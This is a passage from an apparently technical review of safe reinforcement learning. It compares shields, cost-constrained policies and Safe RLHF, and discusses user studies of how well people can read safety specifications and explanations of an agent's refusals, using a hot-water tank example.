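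All of these were demonstrations by research teams, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the use of shields in robotics and autonomous driving as "first steps". In routine use, a machine would run for months with worn parts and dirty sensors, under operators who hadn't designed it. Small risks would also add up. Feng and colleagues bound the risk over a series of runs by multiplying the error budget per run by the number of runs, so a budget of one in a million per run allows up to a 1% chance of at least one violation over 10,000 runs.

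### Language models

Language models have no complete dynamics model of their conversations, because nobody can list every possible conversation or predict how each user will respond. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, applies cost-constrained learning instead. People compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements train a cost model. A Lagrangian method then makes the language model as helpful as possible while keeping its average predicted cost within a limit. The designer needs no transition model, but safety depends on how well the cost model reflects human judgement, and very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it would act as a post-shield, but it would offer no proof of safety without a precise specification of harm.

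## How far people can understand each method's safety decisions

Papers often describe shields built from a model as interpretable and neural-network policies as opaque. Whether that's right depends on what a person wants to know. The operator of the hot-water tank might want to read the safety requirement, find out why the valve wouldn't open at 95 litres, or predict what the controller will do over the next hour. Each method gives the operator different material for these tasks:

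| | Cost-constrained policy | Shield computed from a model | Learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the requirement | A cost function and a budget | A specification and a risk threshold | Failure labels, short rules or a specification |
| Understanding one refusal | Nothing refuses actions, but a critic predicts their cost | A sequence of events that leads to harm | Similar past cases, a risk estimate or a predicted path |
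| Predicting the whole agent | Observation of the policy | The shield's limits and observation of the policy | The same, but the limits may change as the shield learns |

### Reading the safety requirement

The tank's specification takes up only three lines of temporal logic, but a short formula can still be hard to read. One line makes a closed valve stay closed for three seconds. If the designer left out its last term, **XXX** close, the valve could reopen after two seconds, and the shield would still enforce this wrong rule. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studies how researchers and learners misunderstand linear temporal logic. It points out that there is no safeguard against such a mistake, because the software applies the formula whether or not it matches what the user meant.

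In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can check a specification written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical limits and time intervals to the usual operators. Each of 62 participants saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet it.

Participants were right in 45% of cases on average. Always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications in the full set were valid. Participants leaned towards that answer. When a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, and accepting such a specification is the more dangerous mistake for a safety check. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

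People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference between raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. They also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people. The task in the game was harder than reading a rule like "the tank must never overflow", because a winning plan had to fetch a flag as well as avoid opponents. Even so, the result is good evidence against assuming that people can check a specification just because it's written in logic.

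A cost of 1 for every second of overflow seems easier to understand, but an operator could easily mistake the budget for average cost for a limit on every episode.

The rules in Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shield are also short, and a person can follow the calculation. But the probability that an obstacle is present comes from a neural network, and a person can't tell from the rules why the network's output for a particular image was, say, 0.8.

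### Explaining a refusal step by step

A computed shield is usually a lookup table that lists which actions the agent may take in each state, but not why. One shield in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) has 232,216 entries. Someone who knows its safety requirement, to stay 20 metres away from other cars, still can't tell from the table why the car may not change lanes.

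Rieder and colleagues generate explanations from the same model and specification that produced the shield. They begin by sorting the states into four categories:

- *Safe*: every action has a risk within the threshold.
- *Critical*: some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it.
- *Dangerous*: every action exceeds the threshold, but no violation has happened yet. The shield permits only the least risky action.
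- *Unsafe*: a violation has already happened.

The user then gets up to three trees. A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The top-level tree uses features such as distance and speed to categorize the state. A local tree covers the states that end at the same point in the top-level tree and gives the permitted actions. If the user asks about a refused action, an *execution tree* shows what could happen if the agent took it and then acted as safely as possible.

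In the introductory example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The operator asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed.

1. The top-level tree classifies the state as critical because the distance, 4 metres, is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. The local tree permits only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. Above 5 metres, the car could also keep its speed.
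3. The execution tree starts with the car keeping its speed, which takes it to position 5. From there, even braking leads to a collision within the next two steps.

The execution tree comes closest to a proof that a person can check by hand. When the model includes chance, the algorithm collects the most likely sequences that end in a violation until their total probability exceeds the threshold.

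Suppose the tank's designer accepts a risk of 0.02, and an open valve again adds 2 litres in a second with probability 0.1 and 1 litre otherwise. The explanation for refusing to open at 95 litres needs three sequences:

| Litres added each second | Water level | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | 96, 98, 100 | 0.009 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 97, 98, 100 | 0.009 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 97, 99, 100 | 0.009 |

The total of 0.027 already exceeds 0.02, so the tree can leave out the fourth sequence, in which every second adds 2 litres. An operator can check each row against the flow limits and the three-second rule. If the real valve never adds more than 1 litre a second, the operator can also see which assumption is wrong.

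Some shields are formulas, so they don't need trees. Feng and colleagues contrast precomputed tables with their train controller, which permits acceleration only if the train could still stop in time afterwards. In the earlier example, the train had 250 metres of track and needed 261.5, and an investigator could explain the refusal with those two numbers. In the adaptive version, the stopping distance depends on the latest measurements, so the investigator would also need a record of the bounds in force at the time.

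### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues counted the nodes in each tree. The highway tasks have two or three lanes and a car whose speed is fixed or adjustable. In the taxiing tasks, an aircraft has to stay close to a centreline.

| Task | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the top-level tree | Average nodes in a local tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
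| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, adjustable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, adjustable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the largest shield, with just under 70 nodes in the top-level tree and an average of 36 in the local trees.

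Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a tree. For the largest shield, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and splitting it into levels produces a top-level tree roughly 10 times smaller than the single tree. On the simplest highway task, splitting the tree saves nothing.

Some explanations are also much larger than the average. With two lanes and adjustable speed, one local tree has 81 nodes while the others are small. If a user's car is in a state covered by that tree, the explanation is nearly as large as the single tree for the whole shield. The user needs to follow only one path, but the longest path in a tree that size has at least six questions.

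Node counts also don't measure how hard each question in the tree is to understand. The trees stay small partly because the designer supplies useful quantities, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. That quantity combines the gap between the cars, their speeds and the 20-metre safety distance, and it is set to 100 if the cars are in different lanes. A user has to understand this definition to follow the tree. Rieder and colleagues say another specially designed quantity would greatly shrink the largest top-level tree, but finding it takes more knowledge of the task.

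The size of the decision trees also depends on the layout of the environment. In a grid world of slippery ice, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the grid, even on very large grids. They grew when holes covered 20%, because neighbouring holes made critical and dangerous states harder to tell apart.

The decision trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly, but they can still be wrong about the environment. On the largest highway task, the shielded agent crashed a few times in training because the model was slightly inaccurate. An explanation generated from that model would have contained the same error.

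No people took part in these experiments, and Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work. The sizes are evidence that the explanations are compact, but they don't show whether people understand them. Decision trees didn't help participants in the study by Siu and colleagues, which is a reason for caution. However, those trees presented a specification for a whole game, which is harder to judge than a single refusal.

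### What a cost-constrained policy offers instead

A cost-constrained policy never blocks an action, so an operator can only ask why it chose one action over another. The designer can show the operator the cost definition, the budget, the final multiplier and the critic's prediction of future cost.

Suppose the multiplier is 2 and the tank holds 95 litres. The critics predict that opening the valve would earn 0.5 more reward than keeping it closed and add 0.4 to the expected cost. Opening therefore scores

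$$0.5-2\times0.4=-0.3$$

relative to staying closed, which explains why a policy trained on this objective would keep the valve closed. With a multiplier of 1, the score would be +0.1 and the policy would favour opening. The danger is the same in both cases, so the calculation explains a trade between energy and overflow without establishing that either action is safe.

The predicted cost is an average, so it doesn't show how the harm would happen or how bad it could get. It comes from a neural network, and Gao and colleagues found that networks of this kind underestimate cost. The policy is a separate network, so the action it chooses may not reflect the predicted cost at all.

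### Explaining a learned shield

ADVICE, the shield that learns from crashes, can explain a refusal with examples. If only two of the five nearest recorded cases were safe, the software could show an operator all five. Most people can judge whether a past crash resembles the present situation. But the shield measures similarity as the distance between two points produced by a neural network, and neither coordinate need correspond to speed, position or anything else a person would recognise. If the five cases look nothing like the present one, the operator can't tell whether the similarity is real but hidden or the network is wrong.

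A learned automaton is easier to inspect. When dynamic shielding wrongly merges two histories, an engineer can find the merged state and see that it covers both a tank with 1 litre and a tank with 2. If a shield is built from transition counts, the engineer can see that an estimate rests on 10 events in 100 trials. In principle, the trees of Rieder and colleagues would also work for such a shield, because they need only a model and a specification, but the software would have to rebuild them whenever new data changed the shield.

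A Gaussian-process shield can display its predicted stopping distance and safety margin, which are easy to read. Whether the margin is wide enough depends on assumptions about the noise and the smoothness of the dynamics. Feng and colleagues criticise methods of this kind because their guarantees depend on assumptions that are not easy to validate. An operator may therefore understand the displayed values without being able to judge whether to rely on them.

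### Predicting the whole agent

Even a perfect explanation of a shield leaves much of the agent's behaviour unexplained. When the tank's valve is closed and free to move, the worst-case shield permits both commands at 92 of the 99 safe levels (2 to 93 litres) and determines the choice at the other 7. Where it permits both, the choice depends on what the agent has learned about the heater.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents trained behind a shield fail to learn the safety constraints if they get no feedback about blocked actions. An operator who knows the shield's rules may therefore be wrong to assume that the agent has learned to follow them.

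One response is to train the agent to act as people expect. Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) give the example of a car merging into traffic, where the behaviour a user expects can differ from the optimal behaviour. Their agent learns a second reward function that represents the user's expectations, and looks for behaviour that is both safe and predictable.

Another approach is to explain the agent along with its safety mechanism. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 270 people, in what appears to be the only user study of explanations for safe reinforcement learning policies. Participants watched videos of a simulated agent trying to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

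Each participant received one of three explanations. The first gave the predicted reward and risk of the agent's actions in particular states, much like the critic's predictions above. The second was a graph that grouped similar states and showed how the agent moved between them. The third combined the two. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | Agents without a safety mechanism | Agents with a safety mechanism |
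|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward and risk | 48% | 69% |
| Graph of the policy | 60% | 74% |
| Both | 60% | 77% |

People did better with the graph than with the two predictions alone. Adding the predictions to the graph made no difference for agents without a safety mechanism. For agents with one, scores were about 4 percentage points higher when the predictions were added, or roughly 10 answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. Every group had an explanation, so the study can't show how much any explanation helped.

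The study also compared kinds of safety mechanism. With the combined explanation, participants answered 81% and 79% of questions correctly for two agents with a separate safety policy, and 72% for an agent trained on reward and safety together. Shefin and colleagues conclude that separate safety policies are easier to interpret. This is consistent with the argument for shields, but each figure comes from 30 people. The agents also behaved differently, so some may simply have been easier to predict.

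Between 40% and 93% of participants correctly picked the safer of two agents, depending on the agent and the explanation. The lowest score, for predictions alone, was below the 50% expected from guessing. The task was easier than finding a fault in an unfamiliar system, because participants had already watched one agent fail and the other succeed.

The explanations were often inaccurate. For agents with a safety mechanism, the graph correctly predicted the agent's action only 32% to 34% of the time, so even someone who understood the graph perfectly would mispredict about two thirds of the agent's actions.

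*RACCER* (2023) tested *counterfactual* explanations, which show how a situation would have to differ for the agent to act differently, on tasks unrelated to safety. Participants studied ten of an agent's decisions and then predicted its actions in ten new states without help. They predicted better after seeing *RACCER*'s counterfactuals than after seeing an older method's. A shield can easily supply such explanations, for example "the valve could open if the tank held 93 litres or less". Nobody seems to have tested whether they help an operator notice that the shield's model has the wrong inflow.
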